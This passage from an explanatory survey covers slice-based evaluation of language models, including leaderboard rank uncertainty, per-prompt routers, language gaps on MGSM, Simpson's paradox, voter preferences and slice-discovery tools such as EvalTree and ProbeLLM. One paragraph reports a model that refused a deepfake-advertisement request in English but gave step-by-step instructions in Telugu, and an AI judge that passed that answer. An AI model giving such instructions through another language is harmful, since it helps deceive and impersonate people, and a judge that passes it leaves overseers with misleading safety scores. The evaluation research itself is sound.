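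| Prompt length (tokens) | GPT-4 (Nov. 2023) | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2.1 | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 87 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 5 |
| 131 to 239 | 1 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 2–5 |
| 470 to 973 | 1–3 | 1–5 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| 1,127 or more | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |

The order of the five models is fairly clear for short prompts, but the data support no ordering from 1,127 tokens up. The models may still differ on long prompts. One model's lead over another at length x is a + b·x, so any error in b is multiplied by x. None of the estimated slopes b was distinguishable from zero, so for long enough prompts the interval for every lead includes zero.

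Without their sets, the ranks would have been misleading. They put Vicuna 7B, by far the weakest model on short prompts, first for all prompts above 455 tokens, including prompts too long for it to process. The straight line extended a trend from short prompts to lengths where it made no sense. The wide sets showed that these ranks were uncertain. If the slopes had been estimated more precisely, the sets could have been narrow and still wrong, because a straight line may not describe how performance changes with length.

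### Predicting strengths from the text of the prompt

Frick and colleagues, from the Berkeley group behind LMArena, train a language model to read a prompt and output a Bradley–Terry strength for every model on the site. Their method, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, uses no labels.

Frick and colleagues start with a small open-weight model of up to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs 130 numbers, one for each model on the site. During training, the network's input is a prompt on which somebody voted, without the two answers. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the two competing models' numbers into a predicted probability for the vote. Training adjusts the whole network to raise the predicted probability of the actual votes. They trained on up to 1.5 million votes, using each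 vote once.

One version also learns from ties and "both are bad" votes. It adds an imaginary bad model with a strength of zero, and sets the probability that voters reject both answers at

P(both bad) = 1/(1 + e^θ_A + e^θ_B).

Voters reject both answers a third of the time if both models have a strength of 0, and 6% of the time if both have a strength of 2. The strengths therefore carry some information about absolute quality, unlike ordinary Bradley–Terry strengths.

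People usually want a ranking for a collection of prompts, such as everything a company's staff asked last month. Averaging each model's strengths over the prompts can rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose model A's strength is 4 higher than model B's on one prompt and 1 lower on each of three others. A's strength is 0.25 higher on average, but A would win 98% of votes on the first prompt and 27% on each of the others. That averages to 45%, so voters would choose B more often. Frick and colleagues therefore average the predicted win probabilities for each pair of models and fit a new set of Bradley–Terry strengths to those averages.

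### How well the predictions work

Frick and colleagues first tested the method on 41,507 votes held out of training. The overall ranking predicted these votes somewhat better than chance. Prompt-specific strengths beat the overall ranking by several times that margin, and their predictions improved further with more training data.

In a second test, the researchers used the strengths to build routers, programs that send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength. In January 2025, they entered four routers on LMArena as ordinary models. Each could choose among 34 models, and together they received 8,616 votes. All four scored higher than the strongest single model available to them, which had a score of 1364. The best router reached 1389, then the highest score on the site. It led the best single model by 25 points overall, and by 51 points when each was scored on its own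 worst category.

This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old votes, because the votes came in after the researchers had fixed the predictions. It shows that the differences between prompts are real and that software can exploit them. The gain is modest, since 25 points means winning about 54% of votes. The test doesn't show that the rest of the ranking for each prompt is right, because a router only has to choose a good model.

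The gain largely disappeared on LiveBench, a benchmark of 1,000 questions with objectively correct answers. The largest router scored 59.3 and the best single model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 59.2. The router did better at following instructions (75.8 against 72.3) and worse at reasoning (50.0 against 54.7). It had learned which answers LMArena's visitors prefer, which only partly overlap with the correct ones.

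Later versions use more data. In early 2026, Arena released Max, a router based on more than 5 million votes. It ranked first on the overall leaderboard, with a score of 1500, and first in every major category. In October 2026, Arena introduced a version for agent tasks, in which a model carries out work over many steps, and reported that it matched the top models at 37% lower cost.

### What is gained and lost without named slices

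The main advantage is that users don't have to wait for votes on a particular kind of prompt. Frick and colleagues compared their combined rankings for Chinese prompts and for mathematics with rankings fitted directly to votes in those categories. Using 100 to 250 prompts with no votes, the combined rankings came about as close to the directly fitted ones as the voting data allowed. A company could therefore get a ranking from a few hundred of its own logged prompts. The method also doesn't need to assume that label effects are additive.

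Chinese and mathematics are large categories with plenty of training votes, though, so this test provides little evidence about rare topics. A network ranks models on an unusual prompt by generalising from prompts it has learned to treat as similar, which can fail, as the straight line did for Vicuna. Frick and colleagues report no rank confidence sets for individual prompts, so a user sees a complete ranking even if the training data contained no similar prompts.

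A ranking for a named slice, such as SQL prompts, is easier to check than one predicted for a single prompt. The slice's definition identifies which votes to use, so anyone with the data can read some of the prompts, count the votes and recompute the ranking. A single prompt usually has at most one vote, which is too few to test its predicted ranking, and nobody can state which past prompts determined that prediction.

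Named topics are also useful for describing the results. To explain where models differ, Frick and colleagues had a language model sort prompts into topics, then combined the models' predicted strengths within each topic. OpenAI's o1-mini came out well ahead of GPT-4o on "Arithmetic Operations and Calculations" and well behind it on "Suspenseful Horror Story". A buyer can act on such a description and test it by collecting a few hundred votes on horror stories. But those votes would still measure what voters like, and using a ranking for either a single prompt or a slice means accepting that standard.

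## What can explain a gap between two slices?

Suppose a model answers 85% of a test's algebra questions correctly but only 65% of its geometry questions, and both slices are large enough to rule out chance. The model may be worse at geometry. The geometry questions may also be harder for every model, or they may be a poor sample of geometry. The score may also mean something different in the two slices, for instance if the grading software misreads answers that contain square roots. Several of these can be true at once. The evaluator needs to know which explanations apply, because extra geometry training is the right response only if the model is weak there.

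### Harder prompts

The easiest check is to look at how other models did on the same questions. If a model scores 85% on algebra and 65% on geometry, while the others average 80% and 62%, then 18 points of its 20-point gap also appear in the others' average. The model is still 3 points ahead of them in geometry, so the gap doesn't show that it is weak there compared with other models.

Such gaps can be large without affecting the choice of model. In *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of chatbots as emotional companions, average scores varied a lot across the sixteen scenarios, but the ranking of the chatbots barely changed.

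*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measures a question's difficulty as the share of the other tested models that answer it correctly. It leaves out the model under study because that model's own failures would make the question look harder and so seem excusable. The models averaged 62% on the English questions and 48% on those in Indian languages. The paper does not attribute this gap to language, because the questions came from two benchmarks that may differ in subject and difficulty. Attributing it to language would require asking the same questions in English and in the Indian languages.

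Subtracting percentages can mislead when models differ greatly in ability. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, handles this better. Its simplest version is the Bradley–Terry formula with the question as the opponent, so a model's chance of a correct answer depends only on its ability θ minus the question's difficulty b. If an easy slice has b = 0 and a hard one has b = 2, a model with θ = 4 scores 98% and 88%, a drop of 10 points, while a model with θ = 2 scores 88% and 50%, a drop of 38 points. The drops differ even though neither model has a special weakness on the hard slice.

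In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied this method to MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems manually translated from English into ten other languages. They estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language from the answers of 102 models. To compare a language with English, they aligned the two difficulty scales using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank was most stable, then looked for other questions whose difficulty still differed. This separates a language that is harder throughout from individual questions that became harder in translation. The standard deviation of a question's difficulty rank across the languages was typically 48.5 places, ranging from 3 for the most stable question to 92 for the least stable, so the translated tests are not fully equivalent.

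### Faults in the test

Bad translations can explain a gap between two language slices. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) ran eleven models on MGSM. All eleven scored 6 to 18 points lower in French than in English, and all scored lower in French than in Russian. French is one of the languages with the most training text, so the researchers suspected that the test was flawed.

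Some translations changed the problem. In one German question, "every second glass" at a reduced price became "each additional glass". The grading software also parsed numbers in English format, so it treated the French "2.000" (two thousand) as 2. For OpenAI's GPT-5, parsing French numbers correctly added 10 points and correcting the questions added 8.4, which raised its French score from 80.0% to 98.4%. Its English score rose to 99.6%, so the gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions.

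Comparing models was enough to raise suspicion about French, but it would have led to the wrong conclusion about Bengali. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 45% in Bengali, while every other model scored at least 74%. Someone had to read Gemma's answers to find the main cause, which was that it often wrote them in Bengali numerals that the software could not parse. After the repairs, Gemma scored 91%.

Some gaps remained on the corrected test. OpenAI's small GPT OSS 20B scored 81.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in English, while most of the other models scored above 95% in Swahili. This is good evidence of a real weakness, because the repairs didn't remove the gap and most models don't share it.

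The correction procedure may also have removed some real difficulty. Peter and colleagues took questions that most strong models got wrong and kept retranslating or rewording them until models could solve them. If all the strong models shared a weakness in some language, this would tend to hide it.

### Different mixes of prompts

Comparing models within a slice is especially important when they have not answered the same prompts. Suppose two models each answer 100 prompts, but model A gets mostly hard ones and model B mostly easy ones:

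| | Hard prompts | Easy prompts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 of 80 (50%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 59% |
| Model B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 80% |

A leads by 10 points on hard prompts and by 5 on easy ones, yet trails by 21 overall. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, happens because hard prompts carry 80% of the weight in A's overall score and 20% in B's. If both scores weight the slices equally, A gets 72.5% and B gets 65%. Any other shared weights would also put A ahead.

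In records of real use, a gap between tools can arise because people give them different work. This cannot happen on a benchmark where every model answers the same questions. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, raise this concern about 7,156 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from five coding agents. Projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features, so an agent that mostly wrote documentation would tend to have a higher overall acceptance rate.

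In these data, however, the mix of tasks explains little of the gap between agents. Pinna and colleagues report each agent's share of features, bug fixes, documentation and code reorganisation. If every agent had the average acceptance rate for each type of task, their overall rates would all fall between 68% and 70%. The actual overall rates run from 61.6% for Cognition's Devin to 77.9% for OpenAI's Codex. Devin's main weakness was bug fixes, where projects accepted 45.6% of its changes, compared with 83.0% of Codex's. Devin had a higher acceptance rate than Codex on software tests (64.7% compared with 59.6%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

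An overall result can also mislead when every model is tested on the same mix of prompts. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) distinguishes reversals caused by uneven mixing from those caused by effects that differ between subgroups. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute made it more biased about others, and its finding is closer to the second kind. The pooled results showed no such harm, but the results for ambiguous questions alone showed significant harm for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. Weighting the slices the same way for every model cannot fix this, because the effect differs between slices.

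### Gaps that the best possible predictor would have

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease, can score unequally across groups. This predictor gives each person the true probability of the outcome among people with the same recorded information. It still makes mistakes, because that information doesn't always determine the outcome.

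Suppose some patients have clear symptoms, which put their risk at either 10% or 90%, and others have vague symptoms, which put it at 40% or 60%. A predictor that always predicts the more likely outcome is right 90% of the time for clear symptoms and 60% of the time for vague ones. If 80% of one group and 20% of another have clear symptoms, its accuracy is 84% in the first group and 66% in the second. No predictor with the same information could be more accurate for either group. Closing the gap would require better measurements for the second group or worse predictions for the first.

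Here the mix of symptoms explains the whole gap, but Pfohl and colleagues show that this depends on how the groups differ:

- If the same symptoms carry the same risk in both groups, comparing people with the same symptoms removes the gap.
- If the same symptoms carry different risks, it generally doesn't. The predictor can then improve by taking group membership into account.
- If the disease causes the symptoms in the same way in both groups but is more common in one, comparing people with the same outcome removes the gap, provided the predictor does not use group membership.

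In none of the situations they study does making the best possible predictions guarantee equal scores.

Weighted evaluation tests whether a particular difference between groups, such as prompt difficulty, explains a gap. The evaluator reweights the whole test set to match one group's mix of difficulties, then compares the result with that group's actual score. For example, a test set might have 600 easy and 400 hard prompts, with 20 of the easy ones and 80 of the hard ones in Spanish. Each prompt is weighted by the share of prompts at its difficulty that are in Spanish, which is 20/600 for easy prompts and 80/400 for hard ones. The weights add up to 20 for the easy prompts and 80 for the hard ones, which matches the Spanish mix.

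If a model gets 90% of easy prompts right and 50% of hard ones, and 60% of all prompts are easy, its ordinary average is 74%. If only 20% of the Spanish prompts are easy, reweighting to match that mix gives an average of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. Difficulty then explains the whole 16-point gap if the model scores 58% on the Spanish prompts, but only 16 points of a 26-point gap if it scores 48%.

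Pfohl and colleagues tried this on Californian census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Characteristics such as age and education explained much more of the gaps between groups when the task was to predict who earned over $50,000 than when it was to predict who had public health insurance.

A gap explained by prompt difficulty can still be the developer's fault. If a developer neglected hard prompts, the model would do badly on them in every language, and difficulty would explain the Spanish gap in this test. Spanish speakers would still get worse answers because they send more hard prompts. Pfohl and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which can't always distinguish a badly fitted predictor from an unavoidable difference.

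Their theorems apply directly to a language model only when it also predicts yes-or-no outcomes. For open-ended answers, they are an analogy. A gap alone still does not prove a fault, but the theorems' reason for this often doesn't apply, because most mathematics questions have a definite answer and the best possible score is 100%. The best possible score is lower when a prompt leaves the answer open, as with an MGSM question that asked for a duration without specifying minutes.

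The rules about which comparison removes a gap don't apply to chatbot prompts either, because they depend on causal assumptions that would be hard to justify there. Reweighting can still be used, since it only changes the weights, but the slices must overlap on whatever the evaluator matches. English and Spanish prompts don't have the same text, so the evaluator has to match them on something coarser, such as topic or difficulty.

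### Prompts that misrepresent the slice

Reweighting can correct an unrepresentative sample only if the evaluator knows what is unusual about it. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, people without the outcome enter the data 80% of the time in both groups, but people with it enter 50% of the time in one group and 25% in the other. If the outcome were a disease that half of each group had, it would appear in 38% of the first group's records and 24% of the second's. A predictor fitted to these records would look accurate when tested on them, but it would underestimate risk in both groups, especially the second. The evaluator could not detect this from the records alone, and so has to learn from another source how people came to be in the data.

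Something similar can happen with chatbot prompts when users choose them because models fail on them. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?" in their LMArena data, a question that users pass around to test models. If all of them fell in one of the 53 mid-level topics, they would make up about 8% of a topic of average size. A model that always won on that question would score about 8 points higher in the topic than an otherwise identical model that always lost on it. The data also contain more than a thousand bare greetings such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner on 79% of these, although the answers often barely differed.

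An evaluator can remove near-duplicates and see whether the gap changes. They can also compare the slice's subtopics with a log of real use, but this helps only for users who resemble those in the log.

### When the score measures something else

A slice's score may not measure what its name suggests. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) manually classified the errors that a large Qwen model made on two multilingual benchmarks. Most were mistakes of reasoning or fact, and few came from misunderstanding the language. A higher score on such a benchmark may just mean the model has become better at mathematics.

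The grader can also behave differently from one slice to another. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a request for ways to run a deepfake advertisement without the spokesperson's permission. Two models refused the request in English, but one of them answered it in Telugu with step-by-step instructions and a short closing section on ethics. The AI judge accepted this answer because it discussed ethics. This is one example, but if a judge did this often, a safety score in Telugu would be weaker evidence of safety than the same score in English.

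With enough models, it is possible to check statistically whether a test measures a single ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) does this for HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. If HarmBench measures a single ability, two models with the same overall ability should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever built them. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still differ on an item after matching on ability, the item also measures something else. OpenAI, with 21 models, and Anthropic, with 11, were the only named developers with enough models for the comparison.

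### Votes on mathematics and politics

A vote records which answer a user preferred, but the reasons for preferring it vary by topic. In mathematics, one might expect the main reason to be correctness. Jung and colleagues tested this on prompts from LMArena's mathematics category. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to select 2,773 prompts with a definite answer, then used GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to mark both responses to each prompt separately. They kept the 2,143 cases on which the two models agreed.

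Only one response was correct in 23% of these cases, and voters chose it 74% of the time. They tended to make mistakes on complex formulas and on calculations that needed precision, such as taxes and square roots. Both responses were correct in 67% of cases, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those. More than half of all decided votes therefore came from cases where the correctness of the final answer could not have determined the choice.

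A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the link between win rate and accuracy. Suppose one model gets 95% of problems right and another gets 80%, their errors are unrelated, and every vote produces a winner. The first model alone is right on 19% of problems, and the second alone on 4%. If voters choose the correct answer 74% of the time in those cases and split evenly when both models are right or both are wrong, the first model wins 53.6% of the votes. If voters instead prefer the second model's style 55% of the time when both are right or both are wrong, the first model's win rate drops to just under 50%, despite its 15-point lead in accuracy.

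Anyone who wants to know which model is best at mathematics should therefore check whether the answers are correct. Votes are still useful for finding out which explanations people like, and this could matter more to a tutoring company if all the models it is considering get the answers right.

Political questions often have no correct answer, so for the prompts about political or historical disputes, Jung and colleagues had three language models label each response as balanced or as taking a side. Only 6% of responses took a side. The share was highest, at about a fifth, for questions that asked for a value judgment, such as which side is right in a conflict.

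In 81 decided votes between a balanced response and a one-sided one, the one-sided response won 54%. This is not significantly different from an even split, but voters may still have preferred one kind of response, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 65%. A high win rate on these prompts is therefore not evidence of balance. The labels are also open to dispute, because three human labellers agreed with each other less than their majority agreed with the models' majority.

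Moonshot's Kimi K2 fell 16 places on these prompts and took sides more often than any other model. There is little reason to think that voters punished it for bias, because if they had any general preference in the 81 votes, it was for one-sided answers. They may have disliked the particular sides that Kimi took, or the fall may be noise.

### Votes on toxic requests

A model can also lose votes by doing what its developer intended. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used software to group LMArena prompts by the skills they require, then ranked 64 models within each group. In a group about ethical communication in sensitive contexts, two small and much weaker models, Zephyr 7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

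When the researchers read the prompts, they found many toxic requests, which the stronger models tended to refuse. An automated filter flagged 19.5% of the group's prompts as toxic, compared with 4.7% of all prompts. They then looked at votes in which one response was toxic and the other was not, often because it was a refusal:

| Outcome | All such votes | Votes in this group |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic response won | 50.9% | 86.8% |
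| Tie | 21.1% | 10.5% |
| Non-toxic response won | 28.0% | 2.6% |

The figures for the group match a split of 33, 4 and 1, so the sample may be only 38 votes. Even with a sample that small, the preference is far too strong to be due to chance.

Other research supports the explanation that users dislike refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) studied nearly 50,000 LMArena comparisons. According to *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), it found a substantial penalty for refusals on ethical grounds. In the user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people rated every style of refusal below full compliance, though partial help lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

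Refusals on the flagged prompts probably do not explain the whole reversal. Even if GPT-4 had lost every vote on the flagged 19.5%, it would still have beaten a weaker model overall by winning more than 62% of the votes on the other prompts, which it would normally do easily against a model like Alpaca 13B. The filter may have missed many toxic requests, as Zeng and colleagues think likely, or GPT-4 may also have refused requests that were merely sensitive. Re-ranking the models without the prompts that any of them refused would show how much of the reversal remains.

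On LMArena, the people who make the requests also vote on the responses, so GPT-4's low rank in this group partly reflects its refusing their requests. A company building a public chatbot might count those refusals in GPT-4's favour, while a novelist who needs convincing dialogue for a villain might not.

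## Can software find slices that nobody named, and are they real?

Slice discovery uses software to find coherent groups of prompts on which a model does unusually badly. It found the group of sensitive requests on which Alpaca 13B outranked GPT-4. Fixed slices can only reveal weaknesses that somebody thought to look for, and even SemSlicer's user has to supply a criterion. Slice discovery starts from the model's errors, though the prompts a model gets wrong aren't necessarily the ones its users care about most.

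The model must do badly on a discovered slice, and a person must be able to see what its prompts have in common. Either condition is easy to meet alone. The set of all prompts the model got wrong has an accuracy of 0%, but an engineer can't tell from it what to fix. Anyone can understand a slice made up of all the chemistry questions, but the model may do well on it.

The approach came to language models from work on images. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give an example from medicine.

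Programs that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays often learn to look for the chest drain that doctors use to treat the condition, so they miss it in patients without a drain. Hospital records may not label this group. Domino looks for such groups by converting each image into an embedding that can be compared with text and grouping nearby images on which the model makes similar errors. It then describes each group with a phrase whose embedding is close to the group's. In 1,235 tests on images and medical recordings, each with a known weak slice, Domino found the slice 36% of the time, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It produced the slice's exact name in 35% of the tests.

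### How EvalTree builds a tree of skills

EvalTree, the program that found the sensitive requests on LMArena, works on text. It sorts a benchmark's questions into a tree of skills and then looks for branches where a model does badly. Zeng and colleagues build and search the tree in six steps:

1. **Label.** A language model (GPT-4o mini) reads each question with its solution and writes a short phrase naming the skill needed, leaving out the question's particular content.
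2. **Embed.** An embedding model turns each phrase into a list of numbers.
3. **Cluster.** The k-means algorithm splits the questions into 2 to 10 groups. EvalTree tries every number in that range and keeps the split with the highest silhouette score, which measures how much closer items lie to their own group than to the next nearest one. It then splits each group in the same way, and stops when no split scores above zero.
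4. **Describe.** Working upwards from the single questions, a language model summarises the descriptions of each node's children into one description for the node.
5. **Test.** EvalTree checks whether the model's accuracy at each node is significantly below a threshold that the user chooses.
6. **Extract.** It reports the weak nodes at the most useful level of detail.

The fifth step uses a binomial test. Suppose the threshold is 70% and the model gets 22 of a node's 40 questions right. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would get 22 or fewer right only about 3% of the time, so the node counts as weak at the usual 5% level. With 23 right answers, the probability would be about 6%, and the node would not count as weak.

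The sixth step prevents descriptions that are too broad. EvalTree extracts a weak node only if all its children with at least 20 questions are also weak. For example, with a threshold of 60%, an algebra node is weak if the model gets 100 of its 200 questions right. But if the model got 64 of 80 right on basic operations and 36 of 120 on abstract algebra, reporting "algebra" would hide that the problem is in abstract algebra. EvalTree therefore moves down the tree and considers abstract algebra separately. It doesn't search below a node it has extracted, so the reported slices never overlap.

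This approach revealed a gap in GPT-4o mini's performance on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The model scored 75.1% on calculating combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. An engineer could have found the same gap with fixed slices, but only by choosing those two topics in advance.

The questions in a weak node, like those in any low-scoring slice, may be hard for every model. An evaluator can check whether they are by scoring other models on the same nodes, because the tree depends only on the questions and their solutions.

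### Three tests of the weak nodes

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other methods for listing a model's weaknesses. TextDiff prompts a language model with 50 questions that the tested model failed and 50 that it passed, to find what the failures have in common. QualEval uses a language model to draw up a single list of about 20 skills, assigns each question to two of them, and reports the lowest-scoring skills.

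The first comparison tested whether the reported weaknesses hold up on new questions. The researchers split MATH into 4,000 questions for finding weaknesses and 1,000 for checking them. A language model then picked the checking questions that matched each weakness's description. The tested models scored lower on the questions matched to EvalTree's weaknesses than on those matched to the other two methods' weaknesses. The same was true on a set of real chatbot conversations, where the score was one small model's win rate against another, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

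This is good evidence that EvalTree's lists are better than chance, because luck on the first set of questions would not carry over to the second. It is weaker evidence about any one slice, because the comparison used averages over a list or over all the matching questions, and a list could do well even with a few false entries.

The second comparison tested whether each method finds all of a model's weaknesses. Nobody knows every weakness of a real model, so Zeng and colleagues invented results for an imaginary one with ten chosen weaknesses, making it fail more often on the questions that tested them. They scored each method by how well the questions matching its list of weaknesses overlapped with the questions matching the true list. At most list lengths, EvalTree scored higher than either rival did at its best length.

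In the third comparison, the researchers had a language model write new training questions aimed at the reported weaknesses, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. Accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as it did with the same number of questions written from a general description of the benchmark. EvalTree's questions also raised accuracy more than those guided by TextDiff and QualEval. The pattern was similar for a coding model on DS-1000, a benchmark of data science problems in Python.

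Part of the gain over the general description may come from variety, since a list of specific skills leads to more varied questions than one broad instruction. The other two methods also supplied specific skills, so variety is less likely to explain EvalTree's lead over them. The cleanest control would be questions aimed at randomly chosen nodes, including ones where the model does well.

### Skills that cut across benchmarks

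Other tools group different things, which determines how their slices can be used. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) grouped questions from twelve benchmarks by the skills used to solve them. The researchers asked GPT-4o to solve each of about 46,000 questions step by step and name the skill used at each step, from broad to specific, so one question can belong to many slices. After merging near-identical names, they had 332 slices with at least 100 questions each.

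The labels seem mostly sound. Other language models judged 94.1% of them relevant to the question, and people judged 95.7% of a smaller sample relevant. The labels were about as relevant for questions GPT-4o got wrong as for those it got right, so a model can label questions it cannot answer.

Three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had overall accuracies within 0.4 points of each other. Yet Gemini was 18 points more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass, and 19 points less accurate at applying constitutional law.

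These gaps are among the largest in hundreds of slices, so luck probably inflated them. By a rough calculation, if the models get about half the questions right and their answers are moderately correlated, chance alone could produce a gap of about 15 points in at least one of that many 100-question slices. The law result is more convincing than the size of its gap suggests, because nearly all the slices where Gemini did worst relative to the competition concerned law.

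Moayeri and colleagues also tested the slices on held-out questions. They sent each question to the model that had done best on the relevant skills in the rest of the data, which raised accuracy by about 3 points over using a single model. The differences between the models' skills were therefore at least partly real, though the modest gain suggests that they mattered less in practice than the largest gaps imply.

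### Words that one model predicts better

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, looked for differences between two models rather than one model's errors. They grouped single words in context, using about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the higher the probability it gives the actual next word, the better its prediction.

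BehaviorBox describes each word by an embedding of its context and the probabilities that the two models being compared assign to it. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each description from a few active features out of 3,000. It collects up to 50 words that most strongly activate each feature, and keeps the feature only if one model typically predicts those words much better than the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a label for each group of words, and the researchers correct or discard labels that don't fit.

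The resulting slices are very narrow. One contains the word "were" in phrases such as "if you were", and another contains exclamation marks after emotional statements. Larger models did better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect. The method also found differences between a Llama 2 model and an OLMo 2 model, even though the two predicted the whole text about equally well.

Tjuatja and Neubig rely mainly on reading the groups to show that the method works. The groups are plausible, but a model that better predicts words in existing text does not necessarily give users better answers. These slices are more useful for studying how training changed a model than for choosing which model to use.

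### Kinds of error

Two models can fail the same question for different reasons. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups wrong answers by what went wrong. A language model compares each wrong answer with the reference answer and with other models' correct answers, lists what a correct solution needs, and names the first major error. Another step merges these names into categories.

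The method produced 17 categories from about 7,000 wrong answers given by 83 models on 35 datasets. The most common was faulty logical reasoning, followed by omitting something the question required. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning under the researchers' classification. These included errors of calculation, counting and omission. The figure depends on what counts as reasoning, since many mathematicians would call a counting error in a combinatorics problem a failure of reasoning.

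A language model judge preferred the assigned category to a randomly chosen one 92% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, because guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often obviously wrong. A comparison with human work is more informative. The method's breakdown of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was similar to the one the benchmark's creators had produced by hand.

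An error category contains only failures, so it isn't a slice in the usual sense. If 200 wrong answers contain unit conversion errors, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model converted units correctly 100 times or 10,000 times. Engineers can use the categories to decide what to fix, but users can't tell from them which prompts to avoid.

### Newly written questions

All the methods so far search existing text, so they cannot find a weakness that the text doesn't test. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write new questions. The model starts with questions from an existing benchmark and can either move to an unexplored topic or write variations on an earlier question. It can search the web and run code to work out the correct answer.

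ProbeLLM decides where to search next with a rule that balances past success against curiosity:

priority = failure rate + β·√(ln N / n).

Here n is the number of times the search has already expanded a question, N is the same count for its parent question in the search tree, and β sets how much the search favours unexplored areas. The failure rate is the share of the resulting new questions that the model got wrong. Suppose N is 50 and β is 1. A question expanded 20 times with 10 failures has a priority of 0.50 + 0.44 = 0.94. One expanded twice with no failures has a priority of 0 + 1.40 = 1.40, so the search expands it again before returning to the first.

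The program then groups the failures by both the question and a description of the error. To describe a group, it gives a language model typical failures and failures at the group's edge, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The pairs help the language model describe where the weakness stops.

For Llama 3.1 8B, about 240 failures from existing benchmarks formed 4 groups, while about 240 from ProbeLLM formed 19 smaller ones. Some of this extra detail comes from ProbeLLM's design, because variations on a failed question naturally form tight groups. Between 32% and 51% of the failures fitted no group, depending on the model. Across 25 settings of the grouping algorithm, pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of settings on average. The main groups are fairly stable, but their boundaries depend on the settings.

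ProbeLLM's failure rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because its search targets questions that the model gets wrong. Some apparent failures may also come from wrong reference answers. Human checkers judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. In the search that began from MMLU, DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 36% of the questions. If 6.4% of the reference answers in that search were wrong, they could account for about 6 of every 36 failures.

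### Can people tell what a slice is?

When software finds a weak group, a person still has to work out what its members have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people get this right. The study used a model that detects objects in photographs, so its percentages may not carry over to language models.

Fifteen computer science students looked at 60 slices of photographs containing an airplane, a train, a giraffe, skis or broccoli, with three students seeing each slice. Twenty slices came from Domino, 20 came from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and 20 were random sets of photographs in which the model had missed the object. The students didn't know where each slice came from. For each slice, a student saw 20 photographs, described a group on which the model seemed to do badly, and marked the photographs that fitted the description.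 This gave 180 descriptions.

Johnson and colleagues then collected up to 40 photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the object in general. They could find enough photographs to check 136 of the descriptions:

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Photographs fitting the description, out of 20 |
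|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's lead over the random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions based on its slices were wrong. A team that acted on those wrong descriptions would collect training data for problems the model didn't have.

The last column shows that people can draw wrong conclusions from a coherent slice. Domino and PlaneSpot produced equally coherent slices, but people drew correct conclusions from them at different rates. Across both programs, the number of photographs that fitted a description barely correlated with whether the description was correct. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions.

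The three students also often disagreed about what a slice showed. They all gave the same description for only a quarter of the programs' slices, such as one of broccoli on pizza, and gave three different descriptions for 30%. One engineer's interpretation of a slice is therefore a guess to test, even if the engineer feels sure of it.

Having a language model write the description saves time but doesn't solve the problem. *CB-SLICE* (2026) warns that explanations from a separate model may be inaccurate or biased because that model has no connection to how the tested model reaches its decisions.

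### When a slice contains only the failures

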